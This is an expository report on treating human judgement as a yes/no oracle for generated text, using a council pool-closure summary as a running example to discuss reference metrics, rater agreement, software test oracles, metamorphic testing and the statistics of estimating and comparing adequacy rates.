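# Human judgement as an oracle that sorts generated text into adequate and inadequate

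## Tasks with many acceptable answers, and how people judge them

Text generation programs translate documents, summarise reports, converse with people and paraphrase sentences. Human judgement is the final authority on how well they write. Researchers often simplify this judgement to an *oracle*, an idealised function that labels each piece of generated text adequate or inadequate and never errs.

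A spam filter is easier to check than a program that writes summaries. The filter is a *classifier*, which means it picks one label for each email from a short list, "spam" or "not spam". Once somebody has labelled a thousand emails by hand, a computer can check any filter by counting how many of its labels match. Summaries have no single right answer to compare against, because two good summaries of the same report may have hardly a phrase in common. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) defines a text generation task as one where many different texts may be an optimal solution.

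The *system* is the program under test. It receives an *input* and returns a text, the *output*. For a translation system, the input is a sentence in one language and the output is a sentence in another. For a chatbot, the input is the whole conversation so far and the output is the next reply. The input can also be something other than text, such as an image. *Quis metietur ipsos metitores?* (von Däniken, 2023), a thesis on automatic evaluation, includes image captioning among its tasks.

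### A pool closes

Suppose someone wants a short summary of this local news item:

> The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street pool. Repairs would have cost $2 million. Residents will get free entry to the Park Road pool until 2028.

Five systems return five candidates:

- (a) "The pool will close because repairs would cost $2 million."
- (b) "The pool will close after a 6–3 vote."
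- (c) "Residents get free entry to Park Road until 2028."
- (d) "The council voted to keep the pool."
- (e) A word-for-word copy of the news item.

Candidate (d) is false, and (b) is sound but gives little detail. The other three are harder to judge. The reason given in (a) is an inference. The news item mentions the cost right after the vote but doesn't say that one led to the other. Most readers will connect the two, but the council may have had other motives. Candidate (c) is true, but someone who reads only (c) will not learn that a pool is closing. Candidate (e) copies the item, so it contains no errors and omits nothing, but it saves the reader no time.

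Many other sentences would be as acceptable as (b), such as "Elm Street pool to shut after split council vote", so none of the five is the only right answer in the way that "spam" is the only right label.

### How many right answers there are

Translation offers the best evidence on how many acceptable answers a task can have, because the source sentence fixes the meaning and leaves only the wording free. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, about 24 words long on average, and had annotators type in alternative English wordings for each phrase. For the words meaning "prime minister", an annotator would enter alternatives such as "prime minister", "PM", "head of government" and "premier". Software then combined the phrases into whole sentences. The choices multiply, so ten phrases with ten wordings each give ten billion sentences. With all the annotators'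 work pooled, the median Arabic sentence had 21 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence had 26 billion.

Even these lists omitted some translations that other people had made independently. On average, turning such a translation into the nearest sentence on the list took edits equal to 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were for minor differences, such as an optional "the" or "of", or a "this" where the annotators had thought only of "that".

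Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, did something similar for English-to-Czech translation, giving each translator up to two hours per sentence. Their dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), contains 15,431,447 translations of 50 sentences. Two translators worked separately on 25 of those sentences, and their sets of translations overlapped by only 4.4% on average.

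These counts are somewhat suspect. Many of the billions differ only by a trivial swap, and some are bad English. When Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the listed sentences closest to real translations, at least one speaker accepted 90% of them as grammatical, and none accepted the rest. Bojar and colleagues also used a loose standard of sameness. In their example, a city council may have "approved" a regulation or "gave blessing to" it, and they concede that the two phrases are not interchangeable in some kinds of text. Even if the counts were a thousand times too high, though, an answer key would still be impractical. The set is presumably larger still for summaries, because the writer also chooses what to leave out.

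### Comparing the output with a reference

When a task has many acceptable answers, the traditional approach is to collect one or a few of them, called *references*, and measure how similar the system's output is to them. People usually write the references. An *automatic metric* is a program that scores outputs without anyone reading them. The two most common metrics, BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries), measure how many words and short word sequences the output shares with the references.

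A simplified example with the pool shows the weakness. The reference is "The council voted to close the pool", and a candidate's score is the share of its words that also occur in the reference. Candidate (d), "The council voted to keep the pool", scores six out of seven. Candidate (b), "The pool will close after a 6–3 vote", scores three out of eight. Counting pairs of neighbouring words widens the gap, to four out of six against one out of seven. The false summary scores higher than the true one because it differs from the reference in only one word, even though that word reverses the council's decision.

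The same problem occurs with real outputs. Bojar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which about a third of the words in a system's translations had no match in the reference, although people who checked those words found nothing wrong with them. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) add that comparison with a reference becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. Reiter (2026) argues in *NLG Evaluation* that language models now sometimes write better than people do, and that closeness to a human text is then the wrong target.

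Large test sets reduce the problem when the goal is to rank systems. Bojar and colleagues compared BLEU's ranking of translation systems with a ranking by people. The correlation was 0.47 with one reference each for 50 sentences, and rose to 0.69 with 3,003 sentences (1 would be a perfect match). Errors on single sentences partly cancel out over a large set, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether (b) is a good summary of one news item.

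Researchers have been slow to give these metrics up. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics of some kind in about 95% of them. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the papers on translation. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to old datasets, which typically have a single reference per input, and partly to convenience, since counting overlaps is fast and gives the same result every time. Newer metrics compare meanings instead of words, or are trained on past human ratings, and some need no reference.

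### People and models as judges

The alternative is to have people, called *raters*, read the output and judge it. In practice, their judgements stand in for the oracle. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, call human evaluation the gold standard for almost all of these tasks, but complain that it is slow and expensive and that no two research groups run it alike. Raters also get tired, and their instructions are usually ambiguous in places, so evaluators commonly have several people rate each output and then average the ratings or take the majority.

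Researchers disagree about who the raters should be. Von Däniken reports that some prefer ordinary members of the public, arguing that experts cost more and have tastes of their own. Others, in translation, hold that untrained people can no longer tell the best systems apart. The case for experts seems to be getting stronger, if only because, as Reiter points out, people hired online may now cheat by having a language model do the rating.

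An *automatic judge* is a language model that replaces the human rater. It receives the output, usually with the input and some instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. Fewer than 1% of the papers that Yang and colleagues examined used one before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, while the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% in 2020 to 43%. Of the 679 papers with an automatic judge, only 254 compared its ratings with those of people. In a sample that Yang and colleagues had people read, automatic and human ratings matched moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower on fluency and coherence.

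The final ranking at WMT, the main yearly machine translation competition, still relies on human judgement. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) presents an automatic ranking, to be replaced by a human one, "which is more reliable". It cautions that the automatic ranking may favour some systems simply because they generate many translations and use a scoring program to choose among them.

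If raters stand in for the oracle, it matters whether two of them would return the same verdict. The obvious measure is the share of outputs on which they agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, warns that this share can overstate reliability, since two people will agree fairly often by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Say two raters judge 100 summaries and each accepts 90. They both accept 82 and both reject 2, so Pₒ is 0.84. If each had accepted 90% at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the summaries, so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

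The figure is low because each rater rejected ten summaries and only two of those were the same. Had each accepted half of the summaries, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Some statisticians regard this sensitivity to uneven labels as a defect, and James lists alternatives that are steadier in such cases. It is safest to look at both raw agreement and kappa.

### Ways of asking

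The form of the question determines what a rater can express. In the yes/no format, the rater accepts or rejects each output on its own, so (b) passes and (d) fails. On a graded scale, the rater scores each output, often from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, and (c) might get a 2 because it is true but irrelevant. In a comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one, for instance (b) over (c). In error marking, the rater highlights the faulty passages, such as "keep" in (d), and usually notes how serious each one is.

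Evaluators also combine these methods. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), the WMT competition uses two protocols in which raters start by marking errors. Under MQM, the rater gives each error a category and a severity, and a formula turns these into a score. Under ESA, the rater skips the categories and sets a score from 0 to 100, using the marked errors as a guide. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) puts several translations of the same document side by side, so the rater marks errors, grades and compares in a single sitting. Reiter sees a general move away from plain rating scales and towards having knowledgeable people point out particular problems. The reason is that nearly everything a language model writes is now fluent, and the remaining faults are in the content.

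Raters may also judge one quality at a time. Translation researchers have long asked separately about fluency and "adequacy". Celikyilmaz and colleagues explain that adequacy in this sense means only how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps. In this report, the oracle's "adequate" is a verdict on the whole text.

Because of that breadth, a single yes or no may not capture the whole judgement. It seems to be enough for (b) and (d). In (a), though, the same answer also depends on whether a reasonable inference counts as an error, in (c) on whether a true sentence can fail for what it omits, and in (e) on whether a faultless copy counts as a summary.

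## The oracle defined, and what the definition assumes

An evaluator has to define the oracle as a mathematical function to calculate with yes/no verdicts. Von Däniken and colleagues did this in 2022, and their short definition assumes a good deal about human judgement.

### The function and its parts

The definition has three parts, ⟨I, O, Φ⟩. I is the set of all possible inputs, O is the set of all possible outputs, and Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the oracle:

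Φ: I × O → {0, 1}

The oracle Φ takes an input and an output, and returns 1 if the output is adequate for that input and 0 if it is not. The set of inputs I and the set of outputs O may both be infinite.

In the pool example, the input i is the news item. O contains the five candidates and every other possible text, down to a recipe for onion soup. The oracle splits O in two:

R₊(i) = {o ∈ O : Φ(i, o) = 1}

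R₋(i) = {o ∈ O : Φ(i, o) = 0}

The *acceptable set*, R₊(i), contains all outputs that are adequate for i. Candidate (b), "The pool will close after a 6–3 vote", belongs to it. Candidate (d), "The council voted to keep the pool", belongs to R₋(i), as does the soup candidate. Both sets change with the input. If the council had voted the other way, (d) would be true and (b) false.

Candidates (a), (c) and (e) must also be either adequate or inadequate, though the definition doesn't settle which. Even if everyone accepts (b) and rejects (d), the other three can be sorted in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and each is a different oracle. A strict oracle rejects the inference in (a), the omission in (c) and the copying in (e), while a lenient one accepts all three. The definition requires exactly one of the eight to be right.

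A *binary metric* also takes an input and an output and returns 0 or 1, but it may be wrong. It is *error-free* if, for every input, it returns 1 for the outputs in the acceptable set and 0 for all others. The word-counting score from the pool example becomes a binary metric once somebody picks a threshold and accepts every output that reaches it. With the original reference, (d) scored higher than (b), so any threshold that accepts (b) also accepts (d). With (b) itself as the reference, (d) drops to three out of seven, but the good headline "Elm Street pool to shut after split council vote" scores even lower, at three out of nine. Von Däniken counts these as two different metrics, because the reference is part of the procedure. No threshold makes either one error-free.

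The system under test is a function too, π: I → O, which returns one output for each input. It is *optimal* if π(i) belongs to R₊(i) for every i. An optimal summariser can use any wording, but its summary of every news item must be adequate. Real systems fall short, so von Däniken and colleagues grade them by α, the probability that an output is adequate.

The evaluator has to decide what "adequate" means for each task. In one of their tests, von Däniken and colleagues counted a translation as adequate only if no annotator had marked a mistake in it. In another, they counted a chatbot's reply as adequate if every annotator took it for a human's. Neither rule would suit the pool example, because the first could pass the word-for-word copy (e), which contains no mistakes, and the second could pass (d), which a careless person could easily have written.

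Von Däniken and colleagues note that in most real settings human ratings only approximate Φ, but their calculations treat those ratings as perfect. They list this as a limitation.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from examples, uses the same yes/no function. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), each input has a set of correct answers, and a prediction is correct if it is in that set. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) divides plausible texts into valid ones and errors. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reverses the labels, so its "invalidity oracle" returns 1 for a bad output.

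### Eight premises

Von Däniken and colleagues state some of their assumptions openly. Others follow from what Φ takes in and what it returns. Together they come to eight premises:

1. Every pair of input and output has a verdict. Φ never returns "undecided", so (a) is either adequate or inadequate, even if a careful reader finds both answers reasonable.
2. The verdict does not depend on who judges. A political reporter and a parent whose children swim at Elm Street must reach the same verdict on (c).
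3. The verdict does not change over time. A rater who accepts (e) in the morning, and rejects it after reading fifty proper summaries, was wrong at least once.
4. There is a sharp line between adequate and inadequate. If somebody deletes (b) one word at a time from the end, there is a particular word whose loss makes it inadequate.
5. One bit, meaning a single yes or no, covers every requirement. If (c) and (d) both fail, they get the same 0, although (c) is true and (d) is false.
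6. The input and the output contain all the context that matters. Candidate (c) would suit a reader who already knows about the closure and wants somewhere to swim, but nothing in the news item identifies the reader.
7. Adequate outputs are interchangeable. A summary with the vote, the cost and the free entry gets the same 1 as (b).
8. A judge can take outputs one at a time. If thirty summaries in a newsletter all begin with "The council voted", each may still be adequate, and the monotony costs the system nothing.

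Four of these premises are idealisations that evaluators adopt for convenience and probably don't believe. Standards shift (premise 3), quality usually fades gradually (4), readers want different things (6), and repetition grates (8). An evaluator can relax some of them and keep the yes/no format. If the input includes a description of the reader, (c) can be adequate for the swimmer and inadequate for everyone else. Chatbot evaluators do something similar when they treat the whole conversation as the input. Likewise, the "output" can be the entire newsletter.

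The sharp line between adequate and inadequate works like the pass mark in an exam, where an examiner who passes a mark of 50 and fails a 49 needn't think that the two students differ much. Von Däniken concedes that the binary setting is "somewhat artificial", but it makes results easy to interpret. Von Däniken and colleagues ask whether a system that scores 0.34 on BLEU can really be called better than one that scores 0.32, but a system whose outputs are adequate 50% of the time is adequate more often than one at 49%.

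Premises 5 and 7 are claims about quality. If one bit covers every requirement, somebody must already have decided how the requirements combine, for instance whether brevity can make up for a missing fact. If adequate outputs are interchangeable, differences in quality among them don't matter. Von Däniken regards this as a strength of the binary setting, since different outputs can be equally good and graded scores have trouble expressing that. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) likewise assumes that a question may have several correct answers and that any of them is acceptable.

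The premise seems right for many questions with a checkable answer. It is less convincing for summaries, because a rater who accepts both (b) and a fuller version may still strongly prefer the fuller one. The premise becomes more reasonable if the verdict represents a decision, such as whether an editor can print the summary unchanged, because once a summary is good enough to print, further improvement doesn't change the decision.

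Von Däniken adopts premises 1 and 2 for convenience, assuming "axiomatically" that Φ exists and that there is only one, while calling it unlikely that anyone can find an unambiguous notion of adequacy for any given task. But together the premises also imply that (a) has a right answer, and that when two careful raters disagree about it, one of them is mistaken. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) allows for more than one reasonable answer. It compares the usual forced choice, where a rater must pick exactly one option, with a format where the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. A rater who finds both "Yes" and "No" reasonable can tick both in the second format, whereas a forced choice between the two would hide this.

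### The oracle problem in software testing

Software engineers used the word "oracle" long before anyone applied it to summaries. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the term an interesting choice, given how many people in Greek tragedies misinterpret their oracles. A software test runs a program on some input, and the test oracle determines whether the program behaved correctly. In the simplest case, the oracle is the expected result.

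Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that should return "true" for leap years. Suppose it returns "false" for 1900. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, and the function is right. The rule is a *specification*, a description of what the program should do, and anyone who has it can work out whether the output is correct.

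Often nobody knows the right answer in advance, or finding it would be impractical. This is the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker drew attention to it in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. People write such programs to find answers they don't know, so they have nothing to compare the output with.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. In 317, the oracle came from a formal specification. In another 245, it was derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a second program written by a different team for the same job. In 76, it relied on crashes and other obvious failures. The remaining 56 dealt with the lack of any automatic oracle, which usually leaves a person to check the results.

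Software engineers require less of a test oracle than von Däniken and colleagues require of Φ. In Barr and colleagues' definition, a test oracle may give no verdict in some cases, contrary to premise 1. It can also judge a whole sequence of inputs and responses together, so premise 8 doesn't apply. Barr and colleagues also allow a probabilistic version, which returns a number between 0 and 1 when the verdict is uncertain.

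Φ is closer to what they call the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that covers every case and is always right. They accept that nobody can know it except in trivial cases, and use it only as a standard for judging test oracles. A test oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct according to the ground truth, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. An error-free binary metric has to be both. In the pool example, a metric that accepts only (b) is sound but far from complete, while one that accepts every text, including the soup, is complete but not sound.

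For many programs, the missing oracle is a practical difficulty, because what counts as correct is clear. For example, if a program finds the shortest route between two points on a map, everyone understands what "shortest" means, and a slow search through all the routes would settle any dispute. There is no such search for the best treatment of (c).

### Testing without an oracle

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced a way to test programs when nobody can check whether an individual answer is correct. The tester runs the program, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer, and runs it again. If the two answers don't have the expected relationship, at least one is wrong. This expected relationship is called a *metamorphic relation*.

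In Chen and colleagues' shortest-route example, a program returns a route from point c to point a with a length of 34. On a large map, nobody could easily confirm that 34 is the minimum. The roads run both ways, so if 34 is correct, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34. The reported route passes through b, so the shortest routes from c to b and from b to a must also add up to 34. Chen and colleagues planted a bug that made the program overwrite recorded distances without checking whether the new route was shorter, and these follow-up tests exposed it. Even if all the follow-up answers had agreed, the program could still have been wrong, since it might make the same mistake each time.

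Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends the method for software built on language models. Labelling millions of test inputs by hand is rarely feasible, and people may disagree about which responses are correct. Terragni's group collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from earlier research, including one that paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same. The group turned 36 relations into automatic checks and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults.

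The false alarms arise mainly because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of the input, or because two different outputs can both be acceptable. A summariser might return (b) for the original news item and "Elm Street pool to shut after split council vote" for a paraphrase of it. To avoid a false alarm, the tester must judge whether the two summaries are equivalent. Terragni's group made this judgement with a program that scores similarity of meaning, and Terragni acknowledges that the score effectively becomes part of the oracle. The method therefore still needs a judgement about meaning, though a narrower one than whether a summary is adequate.

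Some relations avoid most of the difficulty. If the tester changes "6–3" to "5–4" in the news item, any summary that still reports a 6–3 vote is wrong, and the tester can see this without defining a good summary. Such tests can catch faults with little effort, but they can't establish that a summary is adequate, because one that leaves out the vote would pass.

### Raters as part of the standard

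A software tester who insists that 1900 was a leap year is wrong, and the calendar rule proves it. People who rate text can be wrong in the same way. If someone accepts (d) after misreading "keep" as "close", the news item shows the mistake.

Nothing in the news item shows whether a summary may leave out the closure, as (c) does. Whether (c) is adequate seems to depend largely on how readers take it. If nearly all careful readers found it misleading, it is hard to see what further fact could make it adequate. Here human judgement partly constitutes the standard, whereas in the leap year case it only reports a standard that exists independently. Barr and colleagues briefly consider this possibility for software, remarking that, from a purely philosophical point of view, one could regard human oracles as both sound and complete, which would make correctness a subjective human assessment. That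 description is much closer to the normal situation for the omission in (c).

Mughal and Bilal identify a specification by asking what one would point to in defence of a verdict. A durable written description of the intended behaviour counts, but a criterion supplied for a single judgement does not. They reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the test oracle or acts as one, and just over half reached their verdicts without a specification. Software testing now seems to share some of the difficulty of judging text.

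By this test, a rater can defend rejecting (d) by pointing to the news item. To defend rejecting (c), the rater needs a guideline such as "a summary must report the main event". Evaluators can write such guidelines, which turns part of the judgement into a specification, but people still have to choose and interpret them. For example, a reader who wants to swim on Saturday may well consider the free entry at Park Road the main event.

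This complicates von Däniken and colleagues' suggestion to measure the imperfection of ratings with agreement scores. If two testers disagree about 1900, one of them has made an error, but if two raters disagree about a summary, it may instead be that the summary has no single correct verdict. A low kappa is compatible with either explanation. Showing the raters the source again and asking them to reconsider may help distinguish the two. The rater who misread (d) will presumably change the verdict, while two raters who disagree about (c) may go on disagreeing.

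## Measuring a system by its share of adequate outputs

If the raters' verdicts are correct, an evaluator can estimate a text generation system's *adequacy rate*, α, from the share of its outputs that the raters accept.

A newspaper can use α to estimate how much editing a system will require. If it publishes 2,000 automatic summaries a month and the summariser has an α of 0.90, an editor should expect to rewrite about 200 of them. A system with an α of 0.92 would save about 40 rewrites, which the newspaper can weigh against the difference in price. Two BLEU scores don't allow this comparison, because the difference between them doesn't correspond to a fixed number of usable summaries. Von Däniken sees a similar problem with graded human ratings. It isn't clear what an average score of 80 means for the quality of a translation, and an average on a five-point scale means little without the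 exact question that the raters answered.

An adequacy rate depends on the definition of "adequate" and on the inputs. A summariser that scores 90% on council news may do much worse on court reports.

### Estimating α from ratings

The evaluator draws n inputs at random, runs the system on each and has the outputs rated. Let n₊ be the number of adequate ones. Each verdict is like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability α, so the probability of exactly n₊ adequate outputs is

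P(n₊ | α) = C(n, n₊) · α^(n₊) · (1 − α)^(n − n₊)

where C(n, n₊) is the number of orders in which the successes and failures can occur. To find the α that makes the observed count most probable, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

n₊/α − (n − n₊)/(1 − α) = 0, so α = n₊/n

If raters accept 60 summaries out of 100, the estimate is 0.6. But a system with an α of 0.55 or 0.65 could easily have produced the same count. Von Däniken and colleagues express this uncertainty with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief in the light of data. They begin by treating every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, multiply this flat belief by the probability above, and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. The result is a well-known curve, the Beta distribution:

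α | n₊ ~ Beta(n₊ + 1, n − n₊ + 1)

This updated belief is the *posterior*. It peaks at n₊/n, its mean is m = (n₊ + 1)/(n + 2), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3). For 60 adequate outputs out of 100, the mean is 0.598 and the standard deviation is 0.048, so α lies between about 0.50 and 0.69 with 95% probability. For 600 out of 1,000, the 95% range is 0.57 to 0.63. Ten times as many ratings make the range only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

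The posterior is especially useful when the simple share is misleading. If raters accept all of the first 20 summaries, n₊/n is 1, but 20 summaries are too few to conclude that the system never fails. The posterior mean is 0.955, and there is still a 5% chance that α is below 0.87.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose raters accept 60 of 100 summaries from system A and 50 of 100 from system B. To find out how likely it is that A is really better, the evaluator adds up the probability of every combination in which A's rate, α₁, is higher than B's rate, α₂:

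P(α₁ > α₂) = ∫₀¹ ∫_α₂^1 p(α₁) p(α₂) dα₁ dα₂

Here p(α₁) and p(α₂) are the two posteriors. The answer for A and B is about 0.92.

By convention, a difference is *significant* at level γ, usually 0.05, if this probability is above 1 − γ/2 or below γ/2. At 0.05 these thresholds are 0.975 and 0.025, so A's lead isn't significant. A lead of 600 to 500 adequate outputs out of 1,000 each would be significant, since the probability would exceed 0.9999. The main text of von Däniken and colleagues' paper misprints the first condition as "below 1 − γ/2". Under that rule, two systems with identical results would differ significantly, because their probability is 0.5. The paper's appendix and von Däniken's thesis give the correct test.

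For large samples there is a shortcut. The difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of about √(α₁(1 − α₁)/n + α₂(1 − α₂)/n), and it is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that. When both rates are near 0.5, the smallest significant gap is therefore

1.96 · √(0.5/n)

Von Däniken and colleagues calculated the same quantity by simulation, for systems with an α of 0.6. The two sets of figures, in percentage points, are nearly the same:

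| Ratings per system | Formula, α near 0.5 | Simulation, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 2,500 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Detecting a gap half as large between two systems takes four times as many ratings. If a rater spends two minutes on each summary, the 5,000 ratings needed for each system take 167 hours. Real evaluations are often much smaller. With 527 ratings per system, von Däniken and colleagues couldn't distinguish a translation system with 67% adequate outputs from one with 64%.

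### The risk of missing a real difference

Even these figures are optimistic. If the true gap is 2 points and each system gets 5,000 ratings, the measured gap will fall short of significance about half the time by chance. The simulation behind the table leaves out this variation because it always uses the expected count, such as exactly 60 adequate outputs in 100. Von Däniken later pointed this out and drew the counts at random instead. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 2-point gap near α = 0.5 takes about 9,800 ratings per system for 80% power and about 13,100 for 90%.

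Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, does the same arithmetic for comparisons, where a rater picks the better of two outputs. If one system wins with probability 0.5 + δ, detecting its advantage with 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² judgments. That is 263 judgments for a δ of 0.10, 731 for 0.06, and more than 1,000 for 0.05. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' replies, Lee found that 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 judgments had a δ of 0.10 or less. Lee also proves that when a small advantage is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgments among them helps much.

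An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good. Lee makes this point about comparisons, and it also applies to A and B above, whose true rates could easily be 10 points apart.

Running both systems on the same inputs can reduce the number of ratings needed. The formula for P(α₁ > α₂) treats the two sets of ratings as independent, but some news items are hard for every summariser. Say A gets 520 of 1,000 items right and B gets 480. The 4-point lead is just short of the 4.4 in the table. But suppose both systems succeeded or both failed on 840 items, A alone succeeded on 100, and B alone succeeded on 60. Two equally good systems would split those last 160 items about evenly, and would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time, so the paired results are much stronger evidence for A than the two totals alone.

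Evaluators of language models have been slow to adopt such statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged them to report the uncertainty of their results, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this purpose, reports that most of the literature still treats a score as an exact measurement. On a test with a few thousand items, a 2-point gap is often noise. *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because twenty tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if all the systems are equally good.

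A rough ranking needs less data than precise scores. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, about 1,000 sentences were enough to rank five or seven systems in nearly the same order as the full data. The scores were still uncertain at sample sizes where the order had mostly settled, so the order of systems with similar scores remained doubtful.

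### Near the ceiling

Good systems are hard to tell apart for a different reason. Suppose one system is adequate 99% of the time and another 99.5%. The number of ratings per system at which this gap becomes significant is

n = 1.96² · (0.99 · 0.01 + 0.995 · 0.005) / 0.005² ≈ 2,300

As before, that gives only about an even chance of detecting the difference. For 80% power, the evaluator needs about 4,700.

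Verdicts are less noisy near 100%, where a half-point gap takes about 2,300 ratings per system to become significant, compared with about 77,000 near 50%. But an important improvement near 100% is worth very few points. Going from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of failures, as does going from 50% to 75%, but the larger gap becomes significant with about 27 ratings per system. With 2,300 ratings per system, the comparison between 99% and 99.5% depends on about 23 failures for one system and 11 or 12 for the other.

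The assumption that verdicts are correct is hardest to defend when nearly all of a system's outputs are adequate. If a careless rater wrongly rejects one good summary in a hundred, a system whose summaries are 99% adequate will appear to fail about twice as often as it does.

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty about α. Under the posterior above, an evaluator needs to see about 600 outputs, all adequate, before being 95% sure that the system's α is above 99.5%.

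### What the average hides

Two summarisers can both have an α of 0.9 and be very different to work with. An erratic one might have a 90% chance of success on every news item, while a patchy one might always succeed on 90% of items and always fail on the rest, perhaps the ones that report a vote.

An editor who rejects inadequate summaries from the erratic system can ask for another each time, and has a 99.99% chance of getting an adequate one within four tries. Asking the patchy system again doesn't help, but the editor may learn to write up the votes by hand. If four readers each request a summary of the same item and nobody checks the results, all four get adequate summaries 66% of the time from the erratic system and 90% of the time from the patchy one.

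Von Däniken and colleagues define α as the probability of success on every input, which describes only the erratic system. The definition also fits poorly with their treatment of a system as a function that returns one output per input, because a fixed output is either adequate or inadequate. Von Däniken calls the equal probabilities a simplifying assumption. The assumption is harmless if the evaluator draws the inputs at random and rates one output for each, because the number of adequate outputs then follows the same distribution for both systems.

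The assumption does matter if the evaluator collects several outputs per input. Ten summaries of each of 100 news items make 1,000 ratings. For the erratic system, these are 1,000 separate coin tosses, and the standard error is about 1 point. For the patchy system, the ten verdicts on each item are identical, so there are effectively only 100 tosses and the standard error is 3 points. The usual remedy is *clustered standard errors*, which allow for the tendency of related ratings to agree. Miller brought this method to language model evaluation.

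Repeated outputs are nevertheless the only way to find out which kind of system one has. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. A model's consistency score for a question is the chance that four of its six answers, picked at random, are all correct. One wrong answer in six cuts this to a third, because only 5 of the 15 possible selections avoid it. Multiplying the scores for the four questions gives the chance that all sixteen answers picked from a family are correct.

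The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the family score. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency.

Some drop is inevitable when sixteen answers all have to be right, but its size shows how the failures are distributed. If the top five models had failed at random, with the same chance of failure on every question, they would have averaged about 60%. If all their failures had been in families where they always failed, they would have kept their 97%. They actually averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed all six times, and half to questions that it sometimes got right. For each of the twelve best models, in most of the families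 with any failure, the model failed only one question and answered the three closely related ones correctly every time.

These figures are weak evidence of how often the models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants. When a model needed just one correct answer in sixteen, all of the top five scored 100%, so the measure had reached its ceiling and couldn't rank them. With only 136 families, even that perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.3%.

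The questions have short answers, so Kelly and colleagues could use a language model to check them against a key. Each summary would need a separate judgement. Six outputs for each of 544 inputs would require 3,264 judgements per system, or about 109 hours of reading at two minutes each.

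## Correcting an imperfect automatic judge against human verdicts

An automatic judge can rate those 3,264 summaries in minutes instead of 109 hours, but it will get some of them wrong. If an evaluator knows how often the judge accepts inadequate summaries and how often it rejects adequate ones, they can use a short formula to calculate the system's adequacy rate from the judge's verdicts. In practice the evaluator has to estimate these error rates from human ratings, which limits how many human ratings the judge can save.

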